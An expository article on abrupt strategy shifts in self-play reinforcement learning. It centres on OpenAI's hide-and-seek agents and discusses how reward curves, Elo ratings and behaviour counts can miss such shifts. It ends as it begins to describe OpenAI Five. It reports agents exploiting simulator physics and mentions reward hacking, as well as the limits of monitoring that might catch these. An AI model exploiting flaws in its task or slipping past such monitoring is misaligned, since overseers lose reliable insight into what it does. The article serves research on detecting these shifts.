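# Abrupt strategy shifts in self-play training and how they were noticed

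## Self-play, abrupt strategy shifts and what counts as noticing one

Self-play trains artificial agents by having them play with or against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Researchers have used it for more than half a century, since early work on checkers, and it helped to produce the programs that beat the best human players at Go and at the team video game Dota 2. Agents trained this way sometimes change strategy suddenly. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from the AI company OpenAI, in which the seekers in a hide-and-seek game began to ride on top of boxes to reach hiders behind their walls. Researchers have reported many such shifts, but they have published much less about who noticed them, what those people were looking at, and how long after the shift they looked.

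### Learning against copies of oneself

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings and acts, and the training program gives it a number, the reward, which can be positive or negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. Modern systems store the policy in a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one play-through, which in a game means one game. A rollout is a recorded episode played by the current agents. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one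 moment of training, which can be loaded back into the game years later to see how the agent played at that moment.

In self-play, an agent trains against versions of itself. *Beyond Games*, a 2023 review of tree-search methods, found the term used in several senses, sometimes for tasks with only one player. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody had formally defined it. Their own framework uses two rules. Before each episode, the training program draws opponents from a stored set of policies, all descended from the one in training. After the episode, a second rule decides whether the current policy joins the set and which old ones leave it. In the simplest version, which they call naive self-play, every player uses the newest policy. In practice, training often mixes current and past policies.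 They report that the Dota 2 agents played 80% of their games against their current selves and 20% against past ones.

Self-play can also train a population of policies that serve as one another's opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole field as a population of policies plus a table that sets how each policy's opponents are drawn. This broad definition is useful here because a strategy can spread through a population much as it spreads through the successive versions of a single agent.

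Self-play is hard to follow for the same reason it is productive. An agent alone in a fixed world has a fixed problem, and it stops learning once it has solved it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person placing black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge, after which there is nothing more to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

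The mechanism is easiest to see with two players and two strategies. Suppose the first player always uses strategy A, and the second player gets the same result against A whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. When the first player switches to B, one of the second player's options becomes better than the others, and training begins to push towards it. Once the second player has learned the better reply, the first player may have a reason to switch again. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, meaning a curriculum that the learners generate for each other without a teacher.

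Such a sequence may never lead to anything new. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, it cycles through the same strategies, and an old strategy can return once an agent forgets how to beat it. This is the main reason for keeping past versions of the agent among its opponents, but doing so does not always prevent cycles. Hernandez and colleagues found them in the policies that several variants of self-play produced, though only in one simple environment. A sudden change in play may therefore be a new strategy or the return of an old one, and a person who sees only the latest games cannot tell which.

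### When a change is a strategy shift, and when it is abrupt

A strategy shift is a change in what agents do to win, such as when a seeker stops chasing and starts guarding the exit. A seeker that only runs faster has improved at the same strategy. Leibo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a strategic choice and the policy that implements it through actions such as steps and turns. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an agent has to learn to carry out a strategy at least passably before it works, and the clumsy early attempts may look like noise. The definition also applies to training without opponents, where shifts in language models include reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task.

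For abruptness a working measure is enough. Let t₁₀ be the moment at which a behaviour reaches 10% of its final frequency, t₉₀ the moment at which it reaches 90%, and T the length of the run. The measure is then

(t₉₀ − t₁₀) / T,

the share of training that the change took up. The smaller the share, the more abrupt the shift.

In an invented example, burglars and guards play against each other for 100 million episodes. For a long time the burglars come in by the door, but by the end they come over the roof in 80% of games. Roof entries rise from 8% of games (a tenth of the final rate) at 40 million episodes to 72% (nine tenths) at 43 million. That rise takes up 3% of training, and most people would call it abrupt.

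That percentage depends on how long training ran. Had the trainers stopped at 50 million episodes, the same shift would have taken 6% of the run. The scale of the time axis has an even larger effect on how abrupt a shift looks. On a logarithmic axis from 1 million to 100 million episodes, the move to the roof fills less than 2% of the width, whereas a change between 1 million and 4 million episodes, which takes just as long, fills 30%. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, raise this problem about earlier work on language models, in which sudden new abilities appeared on plots with a logarithmic scale for computing effort. They looked for a jump on a linear axis and found one in the words that a very small model produced. The jump did not appear in the model's loss, the error score that training reduces. Their result comes from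 a single model trained on Shakespeare, so it shows that such jumps can occur but not how often they do.

The choice of measure can also make a gradual change look abrupt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known version of this objection, in which the probability a model assigns to the right answer may rise smoothly while the number of exactly right answers jumps. It concludes that this explains some reported jumps but not others, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures within single training runs. For the burglars, the frequency of roof entries is a fair measure, but the answer to whether they mostly use the roof would change suddenly from no to yes, however slowly the habit grew.

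Averaging does the opposite and hides jumps. Suppose the burglar run is one of three, identical except for their random starting conditions, and the move to the roof begins at 20 million episodes in one, 40 million in another and 70 million in the last. The move takes up 3% of each run but about 50% of the averaged curve, so a reader who saw only the average would think the burglars had changed their habits gradually. The timing also varies between real runs. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found this when they trained single agents to reach a piece of cheese on a small grid, with 14 or 15 random starts for each of twelve settings. To avoid this problem, Baker and colleagues plot each of their three runs beside the mean.

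The measure also needs adjusting for strategies that do not last. Leibo and colleagues recall that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from self-play, rediscovered several standard human corner sequences and later dropped some of them. The final frequency of a dropped sequence is close to zero, so its peak frequency has to be used instead.

Elliott and colleagues' agents had no opponents, yet their policies stayed the same for long stretches and then quickly changed to better ones. Abrupt shifts therefore do not require competition. In self-play, a shift may also be caused by a change in the opponent's behaviour, and a graph of one team's behaviour is not enough to tell whether it was.

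An abrupt change in behaviour also does not imply an abrupt change inside the network. In grokking, where a network first memorises its examples and much later starts to handle new ones correctly, the internal machinery for the general solution grows gradually before performance jumps. Elliott and colleagues saw something like the reverse late in training, when their measure of the network's complexity kept falling while the policy barely changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the time of the visible jump and the curve of hidden progress as separate things to predict. A strategy shift, as defined above, is a change in visible behaviour.

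### Four dates

A shift can be dated in at least four ways: by when the behaviour began, when a logged quantity first moved because of it (its first trace in the data), when a person or an alarm first registered it (first notice), or when an account of it was published.

In the burglar game, burglars might start regularly entering through the roof at 39 million episodes. The training program logs how often doors open, and that number starts to drop at 41 million, but nobody looks at it. On Monday morning, when the run has reached 70 million episodes, a researcher plays back a few games from the weekend, sees a burglar on the roof, and calls a colleague over. The paper appears nine months later. The shift is first noticed on Monday morning. A change in a graph that nobody has opened counts only as a trace, as does a strange rollout that somebody watches but dismisses as a fluke.

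Training is so fast that the time between a shift leaving a trace and someone noticing it can be long compared with the shift itself. Baker and colleagues' agents played 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, nearly four million an hour. At that speed, the burglars' whole change of habit would take about three quarters of an hour.

The first two dates can also come in the opposite order. If the log includes measurements of the network's internals, these may change before the behaviour appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites language models in which the relevant internal structures formed before the ability they support. But almost all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers identify the important structure in the finished network, then check saved checkpoints to see when it formed. The log may therefore contain an early trace that nobody noticed during training, because nobody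 yet knew what to look for.

Papers usually give the date a behaviour began and the date it was published, but not the date someone noticed it. Checkpoints and logs carry an episode count, so a team can work out afterwards when the behaviour began. The moment of noticing is recorded, if at all, in a chat message or somebody's memory, and a results section has no natural place for it. Its omission is unsurprising, since researchers often leave out the surprise itself. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, that such accounts are seldom formally documented and circulate mostly as cautionary tales and amusing anecdotes. Of the 26 accounts they collected, 16 had not been published before and came first-hand from the scientists involved.

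### What the evidence can support

Because of that gap, any claim about how a shift was noticed needs a grade. From strongest to weakest, the grades are "stated", "inferred" and "not reported". A claim is "stated" if the people involved wrote how they noticed the shift, for example by seeing the behaviour in a video or through an alarm. It is "inferred" if the figures or text make one explanation likely but nobody has confirmed it.

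The middle grade is the easiest to mistake for a stronger one. Suppose the burglar paper prints a graph of door openings with a clear drop at 41 million episodes. The graph shows that the count could have revealed the shift, which is useful to anyone designing a monitor. It doesn't show that the count did reveal it, because the team may have drawn the graph after Monday morning to illustrate what they had already seen on the screen. "Not reported" is a weaker claim still, and does not mean that nobody noticed at the time.

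The ways of noticing a strategy shift fall into six groups, which differ mainly in how much somebody has to decide in advance. Training automatically produces the data for reward curves, which plot average reward per episode against training time, and skill ratings computed from match results take little extra work. Neither requires a guess about what the agents will do, but both are crude measures. Baker and colleagues point out that a rating cannot distinguish a new strategy from a better-executed old one, and that a team may discover a new skill without any corresponding change in its reward. People watching games don't need to guess in advance either, but they do need time and some luck in which games they pick. Behaviour statistics, such as the data on doors that the burglars' trainers logged, count or measure what the agents do, so they depend on somebody having thought to log the right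 thing.

Researchers can run new tests on old agents if they saved checkpoints during training. These tests are good at dating the start of a behaviour but poor at catching it promptly, because they mostly happen after training has ended. Researchers can also train an opponent solely to beat a given agent, which can expose a weakness that opponents in ordinary self-play never exploited. Change detectors are programs that raise an alarm when behaviour departs from its earlier pattern, though somebody still has to choose what they measure and how large a departure counts. If a detector runs during training, the alarm's time stamp records when the shift was detected, a date that papers usually lack.

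## Hide-and-seek: six strategies and the evidence that recorded each

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents changed strategy five times in about five days of training. Baker and colleagues published reward curves and behaviour statistics for the whole period. They also wrote down what they had expected to happen, so readers can compare those expectations with the logs.

### The game

One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers in a simulated arena. Each game has two movable ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent can move, grab the nearest object, and lock an object in place, all at the same time. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see whatever lies within a 135-degree cone in front of them, unless something blocks the view.

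A game lasts 240 steps. The first 40%, or 96 steps, are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. The hiders can use that time to run away or rearrange the arena. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If a seeker has at least one hider in view for n of the 144 remaining steps, each hider's total for the game is

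R = 144 − 2n.

If the hiders are in view for 54 steps, for example, they earn 36 and the seekers earn −36. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the arena. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp, and the reward curve measures only how long the hiders stay in view. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* describes the scoring slightly differently, with the seekers losing a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round.

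Hiders and seekers run copies of one neural network, which takes each agent's team as one of its inputs. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, the same six strategies appeared, but training needed more games. They ran the main experiment three times, from different random starting conditions.

### Six strategies in order

At first the hiders run away and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start to build forts. During the preparation phase, they push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and stay inside. Often each hider fetches its own box. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learn to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. After only another 10 million episodes, the hiders learn to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

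The next strategy appears at about 380 million episodes, when the seekers begin to ride on boxes, which the team called box surfing. The hiders eventually respond by locking every box they can before they build.

| Strategy | Team | Millions of episodes | Estimated hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start | 0 |
| Fort building | hiders | 25 | 6 |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 | 26 |
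| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 | 28 |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 | 98 |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 | 118 |

The hours are estimates based on the speed that Baker and colleagues report, nearly four million episodes an hour. The figures in Benson (2019), *Scientists have created A.I. bots…*, are consistent with this. Benson puts the total at nearly 500 million games, and Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told him that they took less than five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel.

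The episode counts are less exact than they look. The count for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine because the paper doesn't give one, and the magazine puts box surfing at "almost 390 million" games where the paper has 380 million. The paper also gives two figures for ramp defence. The counts in its account of the strategies add up to about 110 million episodes, but its section on computing scale gives 132.3 million. Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used different runs for the two figures, or a stricter test of when the agents had reached that stage.

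These dates mark when each strategy appeared, not how long it took to spread, so they don't show what share of training each shift took up. Ramp use probably spread quickly, though, because hiders had little reason to guard ramps until seekers were using them fairly often, and hiders were guarding ramps within 10 million episodes, about 2% of the run.

### How a seeker rides a box

A person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling on it, because their feet push it backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. The simulator has no such restriction. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and this force works whether or not the agent is on the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it. If an agent of mass m stands on a box of mass M, grabs it and applies a force F to itself, the two accelerate together at

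(F − f) / (m + M),

where f is the friction between the box and the floor. For the person on the crate, the forces between body and crate cancel out, and F disappears from the sum.

The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, as Quanta Magazine explains, and by this stage the hiders have locked the ramps at the edge of the arena so that seekers can't carry them to the fort. But an agent can still walk up a locked ramp. The seeker drags a box to the ramp, walks up, steps onto the box and grabs it. It then rides the box to the fort and jumps in. Baker and colleagues show one game step by step, in which a lone seeker uses this method to reach a lone hider that has locked both ramps and shut itself in behind two boxes and a wall.

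OpenAI's post about the work describes some of the six strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported." Baker and colleagues give surfing as an example of how good agents were at exploiting "small inaccuracies" in the environment. Surfing still doesn't count as reward hacking in the sense used here, because the seekers' task is to find the hiders, and seekers who surf do find them.

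### What the counts and the reward showed

Baker and colleagues logged how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each the agents locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. The movement figure for each type of object is the largest movement of any single object of that type during the game.

Three of the shifts are easy to see in these counts. Once fort building begins, boxes travel much further before the seekers are free to move, and the hiders lock many more of them. When the seekers learn to use ramps, ramp movement rises in the main part of the game. Surf defence raises the number of boxes locked during preparation. In that phase, teams of two hiders lock 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three lock 36% more. The paper's text doesn't describe how the counts changed at ramp defence. But both ramp movement and locked ramps were logged for the preparation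 phase, and it is hard to see how hiders could drag ramps away and lock them without changing both.

Box surfing, the strategy that surprised the team most, produced only what they call "a slight increase" in box movement during the main part of the game. This may be partly because of how they measured movement. Pushing a box across the floor counts as much as riding it, and a ride adds nothing to the figure if another box has already moved further. Counting the steps that agents spent off the ground while holding a box would probably have shown surfing clearly, but nobody would have thought to do this without first imagining that an agent could surf.

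The reward curve is harder to interpret. The two teams' curves mirror each other because one team gains what the other loses. The hiders' reward falls while the seekers are learning to chase, rises after the hiders start building forts, and falls again after the seekers begin to surf. In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues added food that hiders could eat only while all of them were hidden. The amount they ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose with fort building, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rose again with ramp defence. An observer could have told from that curve that the balance between the teams had changed, but not what the agents were doing differently.

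But a new strategy does not always reverse the trend in reward. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward in this run kept falling after they had learned to defend against surfing. They write that this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. A lone hider may face nine boxes and two ramps, which leaves fewer than nine steps for each, including travel. Since the reward curve averages over teams of different sizes, separate curves for each size might have shown whether the defence was working for teams of three.

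*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), a study of methods for analysing agents' behaviour, cites the same curve as a case of large changes in behaviour "despite a smooth reward curve". A smooth curve can still change direction, as this one does at fort building and surfing. An alarm for sudden jumps in reward could therefore have missed all five shifts, while an alarm for lasting changes of direction could have detected fort building and surfing but would have missed surf defence.

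### The wait before box surfing

Baker and colleagues write that they "originally believed" ramp defence would be the last stage. This was reasonable, because the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies surprised the team, and at this point they suspected that the run would produce no new ones.

Surfing appeared at 380 million episodes, 270 million after ramp defence appeared at 110 million. At the reported speed, that gap is about 70 hours, or more than half of the whole run. Using the later figure of 132.3 million for ramp defence, the gap is about 64 hours. The list has no new strategies in this period, but the agents may well have been getting better at the ones they already used.

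The time earlier strategies took to appear would have been a poor guide to when to stop the run. The longest wait before surfing was the 75 million episodes between forts and ramp use. If the team had decided to stop after three times that long without a new strategy, they would have ended the run at 335 million episodes, 45 million before surfing appeared. They would have reported only four strategies, with good reason to think there were no more.

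Other experiments in the same paper could not have corrected them. To test the effect of batch size (the amount of experience the network learns from in each update), Baker and colleagues measured how long agents took to reach ramp defence, so the measurements ended before the first real surprise. With the two smallest batch sizes, the agents did not reach ramp defence in their allotted episodes, which shows that they were slower but not that they would never have reached it.

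In their closing discussion, the authors make a second prediction, that the possibilities in this environment are limited and the agents will probably not go beyond the six strategies. They may be right, since there are only so many ways to use boxes and ramps. But if the run ended at just under 500 million episodes, it continued for only about 40 million after surf defence, less than a sixth of the wait before surfing, so it is weak evidence that there is no seventh strategy.

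One experiment can't show how common such long waits are, and Baker and colleagues give one approximate date for each strategy rather than a date for each of their three runs. But the experiment does show that agents can change their behaviour after a long period without a new strategy, even when there was a plausible reason to think they had run out of options. If a team wants to know what its agents might eventually do, stopping training means it won't see any strategies they would have developed later.

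### Surprises outside the six

The hiders' most elaborate strategy appeared in a different game, which Baker and colleagues call the food protection game. Three hiders defend 50 pellets of food against two seekers in an arena with seven elongated boxes. The seekers earn 3 points for each pellet they collect, and the hiders lose the same amount. The hiders have the first 100 of the 200 steps to themselves and cannot move during the last 60.

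After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. When they had finished, the third quickly fetched a box without blocking their way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap more secure. The team called this "completely surprising to us". They had hoped that the hiders would build one large fort around as much of the food as possible, but the hiders never did.

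The researchers then changed a small penalty for hiders who came too close to the arena's walls, which had originally applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the trap appeared in half the original training time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the trap took twice as long to appear as it had originally, and the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers away with a long box.

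Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists four exploits in hide-and-seek itself that OpenAI presented as surprising behaviour. One is box surfing. In another, hiders got ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. Benson adds that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. In the third, seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. In the fourth, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly.

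There are two accounts of the endless running. Packt Hub lists it as happening "in rare cases", when the agents have no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues write that early arenas had no boundary, and that the hiders always won by running backwards forever while holding a wall between themselves and the seekers. By their account, the team stopped this by adding walls and the penalty for leaving. They draw on OpenAI's post and on Jeff Clune, one of their co-authors, who had commented on the original paper but had not worked on the project. Neither account includes a date.

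The ramp trick would have been hard to identify from the movement figures, because ramp movement during the preparation phase increases whether a hider drags a ramp to the edge of the arena or shoves it out through the wall. Someone might have spotted the difference in the number of locked ramps, since a hider has no need to lock a ramp that has left the arena, but only if they already had a reason to look for it.

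### Fewer strategies in simpler arenas

The number of strategies depended heavily on the arena. In the standard version, the program varies the number of agents and boxes, the shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. Baker and colleagues removed this variety in steps. All six stages still appeared when each side had a single agent, and when every game also had seven boxes of fixed shape.

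Removing the walls made a much larger difference. Teams of one to three agents then went through only four stages. With one agent on each side and no walls, there were two stages, whether or not the boxes varied, and the hiders only ran around using boxes as movable shields. Fixing the starting positions as well also gave two stages. The comparison doesn't include how long each version trained. Surfing appeared only after a long wait, so the version with four stages might have reached more with longer training.

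The team also built a simpler arena with one fixed room in a corner, a single ramp and two boxes. Agents could not lock the ramp there, so hiders pulled it into the room before blocking the doors. The agents went through the first four strategies in the same order, but with the ramp inside the room, seekers could not use it to surf. A researcher who tested agents only in this arena would have had no warning that they could surf in the full one.

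How soon a strategy appears also depends on what the agents know at the start. In *AgentGarten* (2026), the players are pretrained AI models that write advice for later players after each round of games. They began building shelters and using ramps within a few games.

### Who noticed first

Baker and colleagues say in the paper that box surfing surprised them, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that "we were not expecting that to happen". The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a republished news report, also says the team thought ramp defence might be the last strategy. In none of these accounts does a team member describe the moment they first noticed surfing, so how they noticed it does not count as "stated".

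Somebody most likely noticed box surfing by watching recorded games. Box movement had risen only slightly, and nobody could have told from the hiders' falling reward that seekers were riding on boxes. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the team's method as inspecting recorded games for interesting behaviour, including exploits of the physics, but they worked at Google and mention this only in passing. The grade for box surfing is therefore "inferred". Somebody may instead have first seen a change in a curve, either the reward turning or box movement rising, and then played back some games to find out why.

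The physics exploits and the trapped seekers get the same grade. None of the object counts described in the paper could identify a ramp flying through a wall or a hider waiting its turn with a box. The evidence for the trap is weaker, because the detailed description shows only that somebody watched the games at some point, perhaps long after another sign had prompted them to look.

The grade for forts, ramp use, ramp defence and surf defence is "not reported". A person could have noticed fort building, ramp use and surf defence from the graphs of object counts. But Baker and colleagues present those counts as a way to track the stages, which suggests they already knew the stages when they drew the graphs.

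A note on the paper's first page credits Baker with the first results in which skills appeared one after another, Ingmar Kanitscheider with the first tool-use results and the behaviour statistics, and both of them with the final environment. If they built that environment after getting those first results, the team had seen agents use tools before the runs in the graphs began. That would help explain why the early strategies surprised nobody. It would also mean that fort building was first noticed in an older run, which the graphs don't show.

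OpenAI later released checkpoints with human-written labels, such as "fort building" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei and colleagues used four of them to test a program that groups similar behaviour without seeing the labels, and its groups matched the labels well. The labels show that someone had examined the agents at each of those stages by the time of the release, but not how long after the behaviour began. For box surfing, the delay could have been anything from minutes to months. None of the accounts explain why the team continued the run for some 70 hours after the stage they had expected to be the last.

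## Reward curves and skill ratings

The reward curve in hide-and-seek could change direction because hiders and seekers have different roles. In Go or Dota 2, where both sides have the same role, an agent playing a copy of itself earns the same average reward whatever strategy it adopts. Developers therefore track these agents with skill ratings, which rise and fall, but often for reasons unrelated to a change of strategy.

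### Why an agent scores zero against its copy

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric if both players have the same options and the same goal. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe such a game by a function φ(v, w), which can stand for the expected reward of agent v against agent w. Swapping the two agents only changes the sign:

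φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

In self-play, w is a copy of v, so the equation becomes φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), which holds only if the expected reward is zero. This is true at any skill level. If the agent discovers a powerful attack, its copy has the same attack at the same time, so neither gains an advantage.

In rock-paper-scissors, the reward curve from self-play can stay flat while the agent's strategy changes completely. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the agent starts out always playing rock. The best reply to rock is paper, so training moves the agent to paper. The best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock, so after three changes the agent is back where it started. Each version draws every game against itself, so the reward curve stays at zero. Each version also beats the one before it in every game. A log of results against the previous version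 would therefore show three perfect scores in a row, but not that the agent had returned to its original strategy.

In practice the curve is rarely perfectly flat. White moves first in chess and may have an advantage, so White's average reward can differ from zero even though the average over both colours is zero. The agent's average reward can also rise when some of its opponents are past versions of itself. Suppose an agent plays 20% of its games against past versions, and a new strategy raises its win rate in those games from 50% to 70%. Its average reward in them rises from 0 to 0.4, and its average over all games rises by 0.08. The rise is temporary, because the stored set of past versions soon includes ones that use the new strategy.

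Rewards for intermediate achievements could in principle make a strategy shift easier to see in the reward curve. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, earned rewards for gathering gold and killing enemies as well as for winning. If both teams had found a faster way to gather gold, these rewards alone would have made the curve rise. But *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the program subtracted the opposing team's average from each player's reward, which kept the total at zero. OpenAI (2018) had introduced the subtraction to stop the two teams from finding ways to gain reward together.

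The team also found a case where this reward did not reflect winning. While debugging, one member set 128 of the network's learned values to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Both versions earned about the same reward, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had never produced the improvement.

### Games in which the two sides differ

The proof does not apply to the burglars and guards, because swapping a burglar and a guard changes the game. The burglars' average reward can be anywhere between −1 and 1, depending on how hard the houses are to rob, and a new trick can change it.

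Suppose a trick turns 5% of all games from losses into wins. Each of those games changes from −1 to 1, so the average rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, a twentieth of the full scale. In a sample of 100 games, the random error in the average is also about 0.1, enough to hide the trick. In 10,000 games it is about 0.01, and large training runs produce far more games than that. The harder problem is recognising a rise of 0.10 as something new when the average is already rising because the burglars are getting quicker.

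Averaging over different situations makes this worse. The 5% might come from a single house out of ten, the only one with a skylight, where the burglars now win half the games they used to lose. If they used to lose every game there, a separate curve for that house would jump from −1 to 0. The combined curve rises by only 0.10, and the guards may have learned to lock the skylight before anybody looks at the curve. Plotting a separate curve for each house takes almost no extra work, but somebody has to decide in advance to divide the games by house, rather than by the number of guards or the time of night.

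### Elo and TrueSkill

A rating replaces the agent's score against itself with its results against other opponents. The best-known system is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives every player a number R and predicts that A will beat B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo system, a player's expected score is 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 76% with a lead of 200 points, and 91% with a lead of 400 points. After each game, the system raises the rating of a player who did better than predicted and lowers the other's. Microsoft's later system, TrueSkill, also stores how uncertain each rating is and can rate individual members of teams.

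Only differences between ratings matter in the formula, so the scale needs an anchor. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets perfect play at zero, using an existing program that can play Hex perfectly on small boards. Most games have no perfect player, so developers use either the agent's own past versions or a fixed set of reference opponents. In *Impartial Games* (2022), a study of agents that learn the matchstick game Nim, each new version starts with 1,000 points and plays every stored predecessor. The ratings generally rose during training, but they measure strength only relative to those predecessors, so an agent's rating can rise steadily while the agent is still far from playing well.

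As Baker and colleagues warned, a rating can't show whether an agent has found a new strategy or is just executing an old one better. A bigger jump in the rating is not much better evidence of a new strategy, since a small technical fix can also raise the rating that much.

Cycles cause a different problem, because no single scale can describe them. Suppose the reference set for rock-paper-scissors contains one rock player, one paper player and eight scissors players, all fixed at 1,000 points. A set like this could easily arise if the agent had played scissors for a long time while the program regularly saved copies. Counting a draw as half a win, the ratings come out as follows:

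- An agent that plays scissors scores 50% against the set, so its rating is 1,000.
- When it changes to rock, it beats the eight scissors players and scores 85%, so its rating rises to about 1,300.
- When it changes to paper, it loses to those eight and scores 15%, so its rating falls to about 700.

Paper beats rock every time, yet the Elo formula gives it a 3% chance of winning. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) warns that Elo cannot predict results in cyclic games and that adding copies of the agents it beats inflates an agent's rating. The rating can still help reveal strategy shifts, since in this example it jumps at changes that do not appear in the reward curve at all. But the size and direction of the jumps depend on which agents are in the reference set, and an observer could easily mistake the fall from 1,300 to 700 for a fault in training.

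Elo ratings can also mislead when there are no copies of an agent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which one agent wins most of its games against each of two others, but Elo rates it the same as one of them.

The reliability of skill ratings depends on the game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes chess and Go as mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. StarCraft II is much less transitive, which is one reason DeepMind trained its StarCraft agents against a league of earlier players. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), many real games have most of their cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at medium skill, with fewer among beginners and fewest among experts. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many cycles among human players rated between about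 1,300 and 1,700. If agents pass through similar levels as they learn, their ratings will be least reliable partway through training.

### Tables of ancestors

Researchers in competitive co-evolution met the same difficulty in the 1990s. They bred two populations against each other, such as predators and prey, and kept the most successful individuals in each generation. As a remedy, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995) that researchers wait until the run is over, then test the best individual from each generation against the best opponents from every earlier generation.

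For the rock-paper-scissors agent the table looks like this, with each number giving the reward of the version on the left against the version at the top:

| | 1: rock | 2: paper | 3: scissors | 4: rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: rock** | 0 | | | |
| **2: paper** | 1 | 0 | | |
| **3: scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | |
| **4: rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The reward curve would have recorded only the zeros on the diagonal. The three entries just below the diagonal show each version beating the previous one. The cycle becomes visible only further from the diagonal, where version 3 loses to version 1 and version 4 loses to version 2. If the agent had improved steadily, every number below the diagonal would be positive.

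Hernandez and colleagues made tables of this kind for agents that learned a ten-round version of the game, saving 100 versions from each run. With naive self-play, almost every version beat some of its ancestors and lost to others. An agent that trained against its entire history came close to the ideal pattern. One that trained only against the more recent half of its history usually beat the versions in that half but lost to ones just old enough to have dropped out of training.

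Such tables need many games. One hundred versions make 4,950 pairs, and at 30 games a pair that comes to 148,500 games, more than eleven times the 12,800 in each training run. Even with 30 games a pair, chance alone typically shifts the measured win rate of an even match by about nine percentage points. Playing this many games takes very little computation for rock-paper-scissors but would take a great deal for Dota 2, where a game lasts about 45 minutes.

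The tables also cover only opponents that already exist. Simione and Nolfi (2019), who study competitive co-evolution, distinguish progress against current, past and new opponents, and an ancestor table can show only the first two. The one-on-one Dota 2 bot that OpenAI built before OpenAI Five clearly showed this gap. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that, just after the bot had beaten top professionals, visitors to a tournament played over 1,000 games against it and found three reliable ways to win. In one, the player lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into following the player around the map until the bot's tower fell.

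### How OpenAI Five's developers tracked it

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them towards the enemy. OpenAI Five learned the game in a single training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and included 180 days of actual training.

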